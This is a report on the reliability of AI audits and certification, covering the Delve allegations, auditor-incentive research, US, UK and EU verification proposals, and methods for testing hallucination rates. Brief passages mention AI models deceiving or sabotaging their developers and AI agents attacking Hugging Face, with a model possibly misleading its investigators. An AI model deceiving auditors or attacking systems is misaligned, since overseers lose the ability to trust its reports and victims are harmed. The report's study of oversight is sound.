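On 3 April, Delve's founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). By then Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, had removed the company from its directory. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of a TechCrunch report of 4 April, the chief executive, Karun Kaushik, said that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, and the company said that it was removing substandard audit firms from its network. Delve still denies faking evidence and has offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which a specialist tries to break into a system.

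*Our response to the Delve compliance report*, from Delve customer Scape, says the allegations are about whether anyone verified the company's controls, not whether the controls exist. Scape also said that the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, had peer-reviewed its auditor, Accorp. DeepDelver found Accorp's name on hundreds of the leaked drafts. If the allegations are true, peer review did not stop reports from being issued without verification. Each firm is peer-reviewed only once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025).

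The AICPA has posted a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. It says it will act against members who broke professional standards and that it helps regulators with referrals, including to the state boards that license accountants. The notice does not report any findings.

In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers that a firm's SOC 2 engagements do not meet professional standards if they all have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reading a single file is often not enough, because a copied report can look normal on its own. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may pull several reports, often about five, and compare them. From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned to contact reviewers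 before they examined firms that do SOC 2 work.

Other companies in the compliance business have been harsher. Probo's *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) complains that firms repeatedly reported for meaningless audits kept their licences. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. Both companies stand to gain if buyers lose confidence in cheap audits, and neither criticism proves anything about Delve.

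The affair has also reached the courts. In March 2026 attackers slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO/IEC 27001 certificate through Delve. The attack affected Mercor, a recruiting company that supplies AI labs with training data, among others, and people who had worked for Mercor sued. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists five class actions. One of them, filed in Texas and amended on 5 April, also names Delve and LiteLLM's maker.

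That complaint alleges that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports. This is the number of SOC 2 reports in DeepDelver's analysis, so the lawsuit is not a second source for it. ComplianceHub.Wiki said in April that the allegations were unproven and that no defendant had been found liable. The plaintiffs would also have to show that a proper audit would have made a difference. The attackers got in by stealing the credentials that LiteLLM used to publish its software, and an honest auditor might or might not have caught the weakness that let them do it.

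### Web seals that attracted the wrong sites

The allegations against Delve, even if all true, concern only one company, and buyers need to know how reliable paid assurance is in general. One of the earliest measurements is of the privacy seals that websites displayed in the 2000s. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged a site a fee, checked its privacy policy and let it display a badge.

In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared websites that held TRUSTe's seal with those that did not. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically tested sites for spam, malicious downloads and similar abuses. Of some 920 sites with the seal, 5.4% were rated untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of roughly half a million sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman looked only at more complex commercial sites, which have more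 reason to seek a seal.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which means that a scheme attracts the applicants it should least want. A dubious site gains more from a badge than a famous shop, whose customers already trust it. Thorough checks keep dubious sites out, but if the issuer checks lightly, they get through and end up over-represented among badge holders. A rival seal from the Better Business Bureau was harder to obtain, and its holders were slightly more trustworthy than other sites.

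Edelman's findings call for caution because he was an adviser to SiteAdvisor, and SiteAdvisor's ratings did not measure what TRUSTe certified. TRUSTe checked whether a site's privacy policy met its rules, and a policy could honestly disclose unpleasant practices. This mismatch is the most useful parallel for AI because a buyer can misread an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the same way.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, brought a case against TRUSTe in November 2014. TRUSTe's website said that it rechecked certified companies every year, but the FTC alleged that it had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled, paying $200,000 and agreeing not to misrepresent its process, so no court ruled on the facts. A badge looks the same whether or not the yearly check was done, so outsiders could not have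 seen that any were missing.

### Changing who pays the auditor

Some of the best evidence on why auditors pass things they should fail comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a randomised trial on this system with the regulator, and published it as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others the researchers changed several things at once:

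- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so no plant could reward or punish its auditor.
- A separate team returned to a random sample of plants, unannounced, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. If all the plants that failed their audits were in fact over the limit, then so were 52 of every 93 that passed, or about 56%.

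Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was compliant. Pollution from the plants also fell modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest sites. Some owners apparently found it cheaper to clean up once a false pass was harder to get.

The trial changed payment, assignment and checking together, so its results don't show precisely how much each contributed. They do show that auditors inspecting the same kind of plant under the same law reported very different readings when their incentives changed, so the dishonest readings were not due to a lack of skill.

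### How far this carries over to AI

AI vendors choose and pay their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants did, and price competition makes this conflict of interest worse. DeepDelver describes a $15,000 quote for a SOC 2 package that fell to $6,000, with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a penetration test included. At that price some of the work has to be skipped, though a low price alone doesn't show which firm skipped it.

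There are also reasons to expect AI audits to be more reliable than those under the old Gujarat system. The law required the Gujarat plants to buy audits, and they mostly wanted a document for the regulator. A software vendor's report goes to customers, some of whom read it and ask questions. Accountants can lose their licences, and accreditation bodies observe ISO certifiers at work, whereas nobody routinely repeated the Gujarat auditors' pollution readings.

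The researchers could count false passes in smoke tests because smoke readings have a legal limit and a second team can repeat them. Nobody can count false passes among ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in the same way, because the standard sets no maximum error rate.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City is the only place where the law has required outside audits of a class of AI products, and the results are discouraging. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the tool.

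The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated anything under 0.8 as a warning sign in hiring. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the number.

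For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found published audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. It applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring the rule. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the title of Wright and colleagues' paper refers to this uncertainty. An employer that gets a bad ratio also has a reason to decide that the law does not apply to it, so the published audits probably look better than the full set would.

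In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. It had also checked the websites of 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line about hiring tools did not reach the right place.

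The 17 cases are potential violations, not rulings, and the auditors might have read the law more strictly than a court would. But a gap between 1 and 17 on the same companies is too wide for borderline judgements to explain. A published bias audit is worth reading for its numbers, but buyers of hiring software can infer almost nothing from the absence of any penalty against the vendor or its customers.

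### Whether certified AI products make fewer errors

None of this evidence measures whether certified AI products give fewer wrong answers than uncertified ones. The Stanford and Vals studies came closest because they measured errors in products on sale, but they did not compare products by the certificates their makers held. A buyer who is told that certification lowers error rates can ask the vendor for the study behind the claim.

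A convincing study of whether certification makes products more reliable would be hard to do. If certified products were wrong 4% of the time and uncertified ones 7%, certification might have caused none of the difference, because large, well-funded vendors are more likely to buy certificates and can also afford better models and more testing. Researchers would need to ask each product the same questions before and after certification, then compare the change with that of products whose makers had not yet applied. Vendors also change their models every few months, which would make it harder to tell whether certification caused any improvement.

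Research on ISO 14001, an older standard for environmental management, gives some support for certification. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it prescribes processes and sets no limits on results. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) covered more than 3,000 American industrial facilities, some of them certified to ISO 14001. The certified facilities cut their pollution more than the others, even after adjustment for their past records and for the kind of facility that chooses certification.

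By contrast, Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme, required no outside audit in the years covered by *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). In that paper, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that the programme's members were improving more slowly than non-members. Together, the two studies suggest that a process standard with an outside auditor can improve results, and that a pledge without one may not. But the facilities studied also had to report their emissions to the government, so managers knew their numbers and knew that others could see them. Few AI vendors publish comparable figures.

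### What an honest audit still provides

Certifiers and audit firms are reasonable to say that buyers should not conclude from the Delve allegations that audits are worthless. *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*, an article by the accounting firm Boulay, argues that audits get their value from independence. A proper auditor tests the controls before forming conclusions and does not depend on a software platform for clients. Boulay sells such audits, but the AICPA's standards also require testing before conclusions.

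An audit in that order can find missing controls. One of the lawsuits against Mercor alleges that the company did not use multi-factor authentication, encrypt sensitive data or monitor its systems for suspicious activity. An auditor who asked for evidence of these controls would quickly see whether they existed. The auditor would also quickly see whether an AI vendor lacked a test plan, a complaint log or someone responsible for approving new models. Each of those gaps makes errors more likely to last.

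An audit also produces a signed document that can be checked later. If a licensed accountant signs a statement that a control worked from April to September, someone can compare it with the facts, complain to a licensing board or rely on it in court, all of which are harder to do with a salesperson's assurance that the product is secure. DeepDelver's analysis was possible only because the reports set out each control, test and conclusion in writing. One of the leaked reports stated that the examination covered all five SOC 2 categories but listed tests only for security, a mismatch that a customer could have noticed in a few minutes.

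DeepDelver recalls that many large companies accepted the SOC 2 report without reading it, while others asked for supporting evidence, such as the penetration test or the latest risk assessment. The writer's employer had no penetration test to show and lost several of those deals while trying to produce the missing work.

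## Proposals for stronger AI certification

Governments and researchers have proposed ways to make outside checks on AI more reliable. The UK wants to train, and eventually certify or register, the people who do the checking. A paper by 48 authors proposes that auditors look inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Some American states plan to approve private verifiers, and the European Union has written checks into law. None of these would require an outside body to measure how often a legal research tool or a customer-service agent hallucinates, but they could make it easier to judge how careful a check was.

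### The UK starts with the assessors

The UK government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* on 3 September 2025, when more than 500 companies were selling some form of AI assurance in the country. The government found it hard to tell how good their work was. People could earn certificates in AI assurance, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them.

The government compared three ways for a firm that tests chatbots, for example, to show that its work is sound:

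- Certifying professionals: the individual testers would prove their skills and join a register or earn a certificate.
- Certifying methods: an outside body would approve the firm's procedure for a particular kind of test, such as a bias audit.
- Accrediting firms: UKAS would judge whether the firm as a whole is competent and impartial.

It chose to begin with professionals, mainly because the other two depend on technical standards that are still scarce. Certifying a method could also suggest that experts agree on it when they don't, and could make it harder for firms to change the method as practice improves. Cybersecurity also gave reason for caution, since approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

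The government thought it too early to set up a regulated body, even for professionals. It asked a consortium to first write a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills assessors need, and a map of the information assessors need from clients. The map matters because clients often refuse assessors access to protect trade secrets. One possible answer is a secure computing environment where an assessor can test a model without taking anything away. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted such an environment with Anthropic and OpenMined.

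A year later, all three were still unfinished. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the trade association's announcement of a meeting, described work on them as "underway". BCS, the computing institute, was chairing the consortium, but the profession still had no agreed list of skills and no body to uphold standards. The government had planned to open an £11 million fund for new assurance tools in spring 2026, but the fund was apparently only just opening. The most relevant news for buyers was a new Centre for AI Measurement under the National Physical Laboratory, because vendors' accuracy claims lack common measurements.

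The UK plan would still have the assessed firm hire and pay the assessor, and it sets no penalty for a bad assessment. Registration would help most where assessors lack skill. But in the Gujarat pollution trial, auditors reported false readings because of their incentives, and a register would change such incentives only if assessors could be removed from it. The roadmap also excludes the certification of AI products, so a buyer would learn more about the assessor than about the product.

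### Four levels of assurance for the largest developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out a more ambitious plan in January. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes frontier AI audits. AVERI's funders include AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, and Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed AI verifiers. Both have staff among the paper's authors. Not all the authors endorse every claim in the paper.

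One proposal would have outside experts use confidential information to check the safety and security claims of leading AI developers. Its four AI Assurance Levels indicate how strong a conclusion an audit can support.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the findings can support | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning and some internal information | Some mistakes would come to light, but the auditor relies heavily on the company's word | Yes, in early pilots |
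| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's internals, samples of logs, safety documents, and staff in several departments | The auditor can repeat some of the company's tests and check that the audited model is the one in use | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | The full internals of every model, and anything else that causes concern | The auditor can look for subtle errors and deliberate deception | No |
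| 4, very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, computing hardware and decision-making | The auditor can rule out significant deception | No |

Brundage and colleagues criticize today's assessments, saying that most outside evaluators get the same access as ordinary users and test a system once, and that developers can influence when the test happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. They rate the best current work at Level 1, citing a review by METR, an independent evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.

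The audited company would usually have a chance to fix problems before the auditor published a summary. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work.

These audits would not cover most enterprise vendors. The plan applies to developers whose models are within about a year of the best available, and leaves out companies that only build products on other firms' models. It also concentrates on serious harm. When Brundage and colleagues compared their risk categories with 300 recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, they set aside a case of invented citations in a book as too minor, though a law firm would probably rank invented citations among its main concerns.

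Under one proposal, an audit of a product built on a leading model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. That is reasonable for hidden dangers such as deliberate deception. But a buyer can measure how often a legal research tool misstates the law by testing the finished tool, without seeing inside the model.

Buyers can still use the scale to question a vendor who says its product is "independently audited". They can ask whether the auditor saw anything that an ordinary customer can't, whether the auditor repeated any of the vendor's own tests, and whether anyone confirmed that the tested version is the one on sale. A vendor who can answer yes to all three has something close to a Level 2 audit.

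However, more access does not always produce more useful results. Stanford researchers tested legal tools with only a customer's access, which is less than Level 1 requires, but their findings gave law firms more information about hallucination than a Level 3 audit of cybersecurity would.

### Licensed verifiers in the United States

Several American proposals would have the state approve private companies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess AI systems. California became the first state to enact a full framework when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 on 9 September 2026. Business groups had objected to earlier bills requiring AI audits, partly because hardly anyone was qualified to do them. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, concluded that those efforts lacked rules on who may audit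 and to what standard.

SB 813 deals with the first half of that problem. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how verifiers apply, what expertise and independence they need, and when they lose their status. No one is required to hire a verifier. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

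The June version of the bill would have been more useful to software buyers because it called for a state commission to publish standards for the safety, efficacy, reliability and security of AI systems. Legislators later dropped the commission and the standards, so each verifier will propose its own tests when it applies. Verifiers must report to the state every year on their methods and funding, but the law does not require them to publish their audit results.

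Other states have gone in similar directions:

- Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot that allows up to five verifiers. An April bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) has it running from July 2027 to June 2030. The pilot later moved to another bill with substantially similar terms, according to a second Connecticut General Assembly (2026) analysis.
- Ohio's House Bill 628 would have the attorney general license verifiers. It was still in committee in late May, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*.
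- Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea, Fathom reports.
- Illinois legislators passed a bill requiring yearly outside audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. By July the governor had signalled that he would sign it.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, licensed verifiers would assess the very largest developers. The bill concerns catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so it would not cover a chatbot that invents a refund policy.

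#### Should verification protect a company in court?

One of the main differences between these bills has been whether verified companies should get legal protection. Such protection would matter if, for example, a verified AI agent at a pharmacy told a customer to take a dangerous dose and the customer sued the developer.

Under the 2025 version of SB 813, a court hearing a customer's lawsuit would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the customer showed otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) compares successive drafts and shows that later versions dropped this presumption. Under the law as signed, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit, so a court can give a thorough audit much more weight than a superficial one.

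Ohio's bill would protect developers more strongly. Maisva (2026), in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, explains that the court would presume the developer is not liable. To overcome that presumption, the customer would need clear and convincing evidence of misconduct, such as hiding a known flaw from the verifier, and would have to show that it helped cause the injury. Connecticut's pilot takes a middle course. A company can use its verification as evidence in a private lawsuit over injury or property damage, but not when the state brings a case against it.

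Supporters argue that companies need a reason to volunteer. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, calls the advantage in court a market incentive for taking part. However, a strong presumption shifts the loss from a verifier's mistake to the injured person, who had no say in choosing the verifier. It also gives the developer less to fear from flaws the verifier missed.

Ohio's proposal would require the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence if a product it verified caused a material harm of the kind it was licensed to prevent. This would make verifiers careful, but it could also punish a good one for a single unlucky accident. The federal bill is fairer because a verifier that had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate fix could keep its licence if the developer ignored the advice. But an earlier federal draft, from June, would have protected verifiers from liability, according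 to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Combined with a presumption like Ohio's, that protection could leave an injured customer unable to sue anyone successfully.

Neither side of this argument is likely to help enterprise buyers much. The Ohio and Connecticut provisions concern personal injury and property damage, but when a legal tool misstates a deadline or a support agent promises the wrong refund, the loss is usually financial. The contract provides most of the buyer's protection against ordinary errors.

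### The EU's conformity assessment

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for "high-risk" AI systems. In this assessment, the supplier shows that the system meets the legal requirements before selling it. High-risk systems are either part of products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices, or intended for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring, credit scoring, education and some police work.

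A product's intended use determines whether it is on the high-risk list. A legal research assistant for law firms is not on it, but one intended to help judges research and apply the law generally is on it. An ordinary customer-service chatbot is usually not high-risk either, although the company must make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

For most uses on the list, the supplier carries out the assessment itself:

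1. It checks that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It compares the system's technical documentation with the requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy.
3. It confirms that it designed the system, and will monitor it after sale, as the documentation describes.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and, in most cases, registers the system in an EU database.

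A CE mark on a hiring tool will therefore usually mean that the vendor assessed its own product. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the main exception on the list. Their suppliers need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless they have fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for that kind of product, so a notified body would examine many medical devices. The supplier pays for the examination. The notified body can suspend or withdraw its certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements. National authorities can order any unsafe or non-compliant system off the market.

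If a company follows a harmonised standard, regulators presume that it meets the matching parts of the EU AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies writing these standards, missed their 2025 deadline. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so a vendor can't use that certificate as proof that it complies with the Act.

The delay also affected the Act's timetable. The original text applied the high-risk rules to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates. In May 2026 the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. On that timetable, a vendor that advertises conformity today is not yet legally required to conform, and a buyer should ask which requirements the vendor checked and against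 which draft standards.

The EU AI Act's most useful rule for buyers requires vendors of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy, and the measures they used, in the instructions for use. A buyer could compare a vendor's advertising with that figure, although the vendor still chooses the measure.

The EU has a separate arrangement for general-purpose models, which many products depend on. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that a panel of 60 independent experts, set up on 1 June, can alert the Commission to serious risks from these models. The panel does not certify products.

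### Three problems that remain

AI products can change every week, audited companies usually pay their own auditors, and there is no agreed measure of hallucination. The proposals deal best with frequent product changes and worst with measuring hallucination.

| Proposal | When the product changes | Who pays the checker | How it would measure hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK roadmap | No rule | The assessed firm | No measure; a new centre works on AI measurement in general |
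| Frontier AI auditing | Findings lapse when their stated assumptions stop being true | Usually the audited company, with safeguards | No measure |
| California SB 813 | No duty to audit again | The audited company may pay, but not according to the result | Each verifier proposes its own tests |
| Ohio and Connecticut | Verifiers monitor continuously or reassess after a material change | No central fund; rules on independence | Each verifier proposes measures and targets, and the state approves them |
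| EU AI Act | New assessment after a substantial modification | The supplier | The supplier states accuracy with measures it chooses |

#### Products that change weekly

A vendor that updates its product every week will release about 156 versions during the life of a three-year certificate. If approval took as long as it does under the Common Criteria, the vendor would release 26 to 52 versions before receiving the certificate.

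Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding should list the conditions under which it holds and expire when one of them changes. For a research assistant, these might be the model version, the vendor's hidden instructions to the model, and the documents it searches. The conditions are hard to choose. If any change cancels the audit, a product updated weekly will be unaudited most of the time. If only big changes do, a run of small ones can go unchecked, as under AIUC-1 and the "material change" and "substantial modification" rules in Connecticut and the EU. The paper proposes automating the tests of things that change quickly and saving lengthy examinations for things that change slowly, such as how the company decides to release a model. This is probably the most practical idea in any of the proposals, and vendors could adopt it without a new law.

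#### Auditors paid by the audited

California's ban on paying auditors based on their findings removes the most blatant conflict of interest, but auditors would still depend on their clients for repeat business. None of the proposals would both assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund, as the Gujarat trial did. Brundage and colleagues want rules that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Anthropic went a little further in June 2026 and proposed that governments fund evaluators or arrange a common pool of money for them.

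METR's recent investigation of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, shows how awkward the present arrangement can become. According to TNW, METR used an OpenAI model to read more than 70,000 messages among some 1,200 agents, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. METR may have done the best job possible in six days, but it depended on OpenAI for both its money and its main tool.

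#### No agreed measure of hallucination

Ohio and Connecticut would make each verifier define an acceptable level of risk and explain how it will measure that risk, which is more than ISO/IEC 42001 requires. But two verifiers could choose very different definitions. Suppose one allows legal tools to make errors in 2% of sentences, and another in 5% of answers. If errors fall at random, the first limit would allow an error in about a third of 20-sentence answers, so it is much looser for answers of that length despite its lower percentage. Customers would have to read both definitions to learn that the two approved products had met different limits.

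The states could solve this by requiring verifiers of similar products to use the same definition. California's June draft might have led to a shared definition, because the commission would have set common standards. The UK's measurement centre might eventually provide one, but techUK did not mention any work on hallucination.

### Cost, small vendors and false comfort

Trade groups object that AI companies would face conflicting requirements in different states. TechNet, an American technology association, cited Ohio and Connecticut when it opposed SB 813. Connecticut's pilot partly addresses this objection, because the officials who evaluate it must recommend ways for states to recognise each other's verifications. California's agency must also, where practical, accept audits a company has already had for similar purposes.

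Any extra cost would burden small vendors most. A $100,000 audit would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $1 million a year, but only 0.001% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion. The American state schemes for verifying products are voluntary, and the mandatory audits in Illinois and the federal bill apply only to big developers, which addresses this concern well for now. But techUK reports that purchasing teams increasingly treat AI governance as a contract requirement, so small vendors could end up needing a voluntary certificate to win contracts.

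Brundage and colleagues respond that a shared audit saves money overall. If 200 customers would otherwise each spend $5,000 checking the same vendor, one $100,000 audit costs a tenth as much. They also argue that careful companies now bear costs that careless rivals avoid while making the same claims, and that audits would let customers tell the two groups apart. This depends on the quality of the audits, because lax checks can attract less trustworthy companies, as Edelman found with web privacy seals.

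Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false comfort, noting that the public tends to believe a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less. Their scale is meant to help by showing how deeply the auditor looked, but a label such as "Level 1" could become a badge that few customers understand.

The American verifier schemes face the same risk. California must publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, whereas Fathom describes Connecticut's verification as a "trusted seal of approval". A salesperson is more likely to repeat Fathom's phrase than California's notice.

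## Choosing the test questions and the sample size

A buyer can't learn from any of these schemes how often a product will answer the buyer's own questions incorrectly. To find out, the buyer has to run a test, and the result depends heavily on which questions they ask and how many. Suppose a home insurer is considering an assistant that answers customers' questions from the company's policy documents.

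### Why demonstrations and public benchmarks mislead

Vendors build demonstrations from questions that worked in rehearsal. If the assistant gets 10% of customers' questions wrong, the vendor still has 90 good answers in every 100 to choose from, so a demonstration can be faultless at almost any error rate. The vendor need not be dishonest, because hardly anyone keeps a question that failed in rehearsal.

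Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark, so a model may have been trained on them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government AI bodies, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* that systems trained on a benchmark may score higher than they would on unseen questions. Outsiders can rarely tell how much higher, so a buyer can't correct the score. For this reason, NIST is starting a programme that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment, but its first tasks involve images.

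Most benchmarks, like AA-Omniscience, also test a model without the buyer's documents, so they don't measure how well the assistant handles the insurer's policies, including the badly written ones.

### Drawing questions from real work

The best source of questions is a record of what people have already asked. The insurer can export three months of calls and emails, remove names and policy numbers, and use a spreadsheet to pick rows at random. Staff who choose by hand tend to pick the questions they remember, which are often unusual. Misspellings and half-finished sentences should stay in, because customers will keep writing that way. If there is no record, future users can note down their questions for a couple of weeks.

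A purely random sample may contain few of the questions where a mistake is expensive. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from the Singapore government's digital agency, IMDA, advises testers to include both common questions and those where accuracy is critical, and to involve subject experts. The insurer could therefore stratify the record, sorting it into groups and drawing from each. Two useful criteria are whether a wrong answer would cost someone money and whether the answer is in one document or requires combining several.

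If the insurer draws more heavily from one group, it has to correct for that afterwards. Suppose 10% of real questions are high-risk, but the insurer tests 100 high-risk and 100 routine questions. The assistant gets 9 of the high-risk ones and 1 of the routine ones wrong, so its error rate on the test is 10 in 200, or 5%. Weighting each group by its share of real questions gives an estimated error rate in everyday use of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9%, or 1.8%.

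Some testers use AI to write extra questions. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes how the firm tested a RAG assistant on Singapore Airlines' website with 2,800 questions. Software generated about two-thirds of them. The rest were reworded versions of the airline's own test questions, with changes such as synonyms and misspellings. Generating questions this way covers many topics with little manual work. However, questions that a model writes from a document tend to have an answer in that document and to share its vocabulary, which may make them easier than customers' questions. A buyer who uses generated questions should report their results separately.

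### Missing answers and false premises

Some test questions should have no answer in the documents. The insurer could remove its flood policy from the test system and ask how much a customer must pay towards a flood claim. A good assistant would say it can't find the answer. IMDA describes KnowOrNot, a free tool from the Singapore government that automates this by removing one piece of information at a time and checking whether the system still tries to answer.

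Other questions should contain a false assumption, such as "Why did you stop covering storm damage last year?" when the insurer never stopped. The assumptions should be plausible, and the best ones come from misunderstandings staff have encountered. A few off-topic requests are also useful, especially ones close to the product's subject, such as a request to cancel a neighbour's policy.

The insurer should report these results separately, because it chose how many such questions to include. Adding 50 of them to a test of 200 ordinary questions could raise or lower the overall rate even if the product stayed the same.

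### Secrecy and settings

The vendor should not see the questions before the test, because its engineers could adjust the product until those questions worked. Once the insurer has run them on the vendor's servers, they may be in the vendor's logs, so the insurer should assume they are no longer secret. It can draw a second set of questions when it draws the first and keep it back to check any fixes.

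The insurer also needs to test the configuration it will buy, with the same model version, effort setting and search tools, connected to the same documents. A vendor may run the trial at a higher setting than the quoted price covers, or tidy the documents beforehand. If the vendor changes the product halfway through, the answers before and after the change come from different products, and the insurer should start again with the second set.

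### What a clean result proves

Even if the assistant answers every question correctly, its true error rate could be above zero. The insurer can calculate a 95% upper bound on that rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent answers all being correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, a perfect score would be even less likely.

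Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers have used it to qualify reports of operations without complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder addressed mainly to surgeons, credits a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley.

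| Independent answers, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| about 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The last row shows the test size needed to support a claim like that of Pieces Technologies, which advertised fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000. One person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 28 years to check that many answers at ten minutes each.

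IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Those numbers are reasonable for finding common faults, but the table shows that a clean result on 30 questions proves little. IMDA writes that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 questions. But at that failure rate, 10,000 questions give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. A 99.99% chance takes about 92,100 questions.

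### When there are errors

If the assistant gets 3 of 200 answers wrong, the best estimate of its error rate is 1.5%, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. The product could therefore make as few as one error in 300 answers or as many as one in 23. A buyer who cares only about the worst case can use the one-sided 95% upper bound, which is 3.8%.

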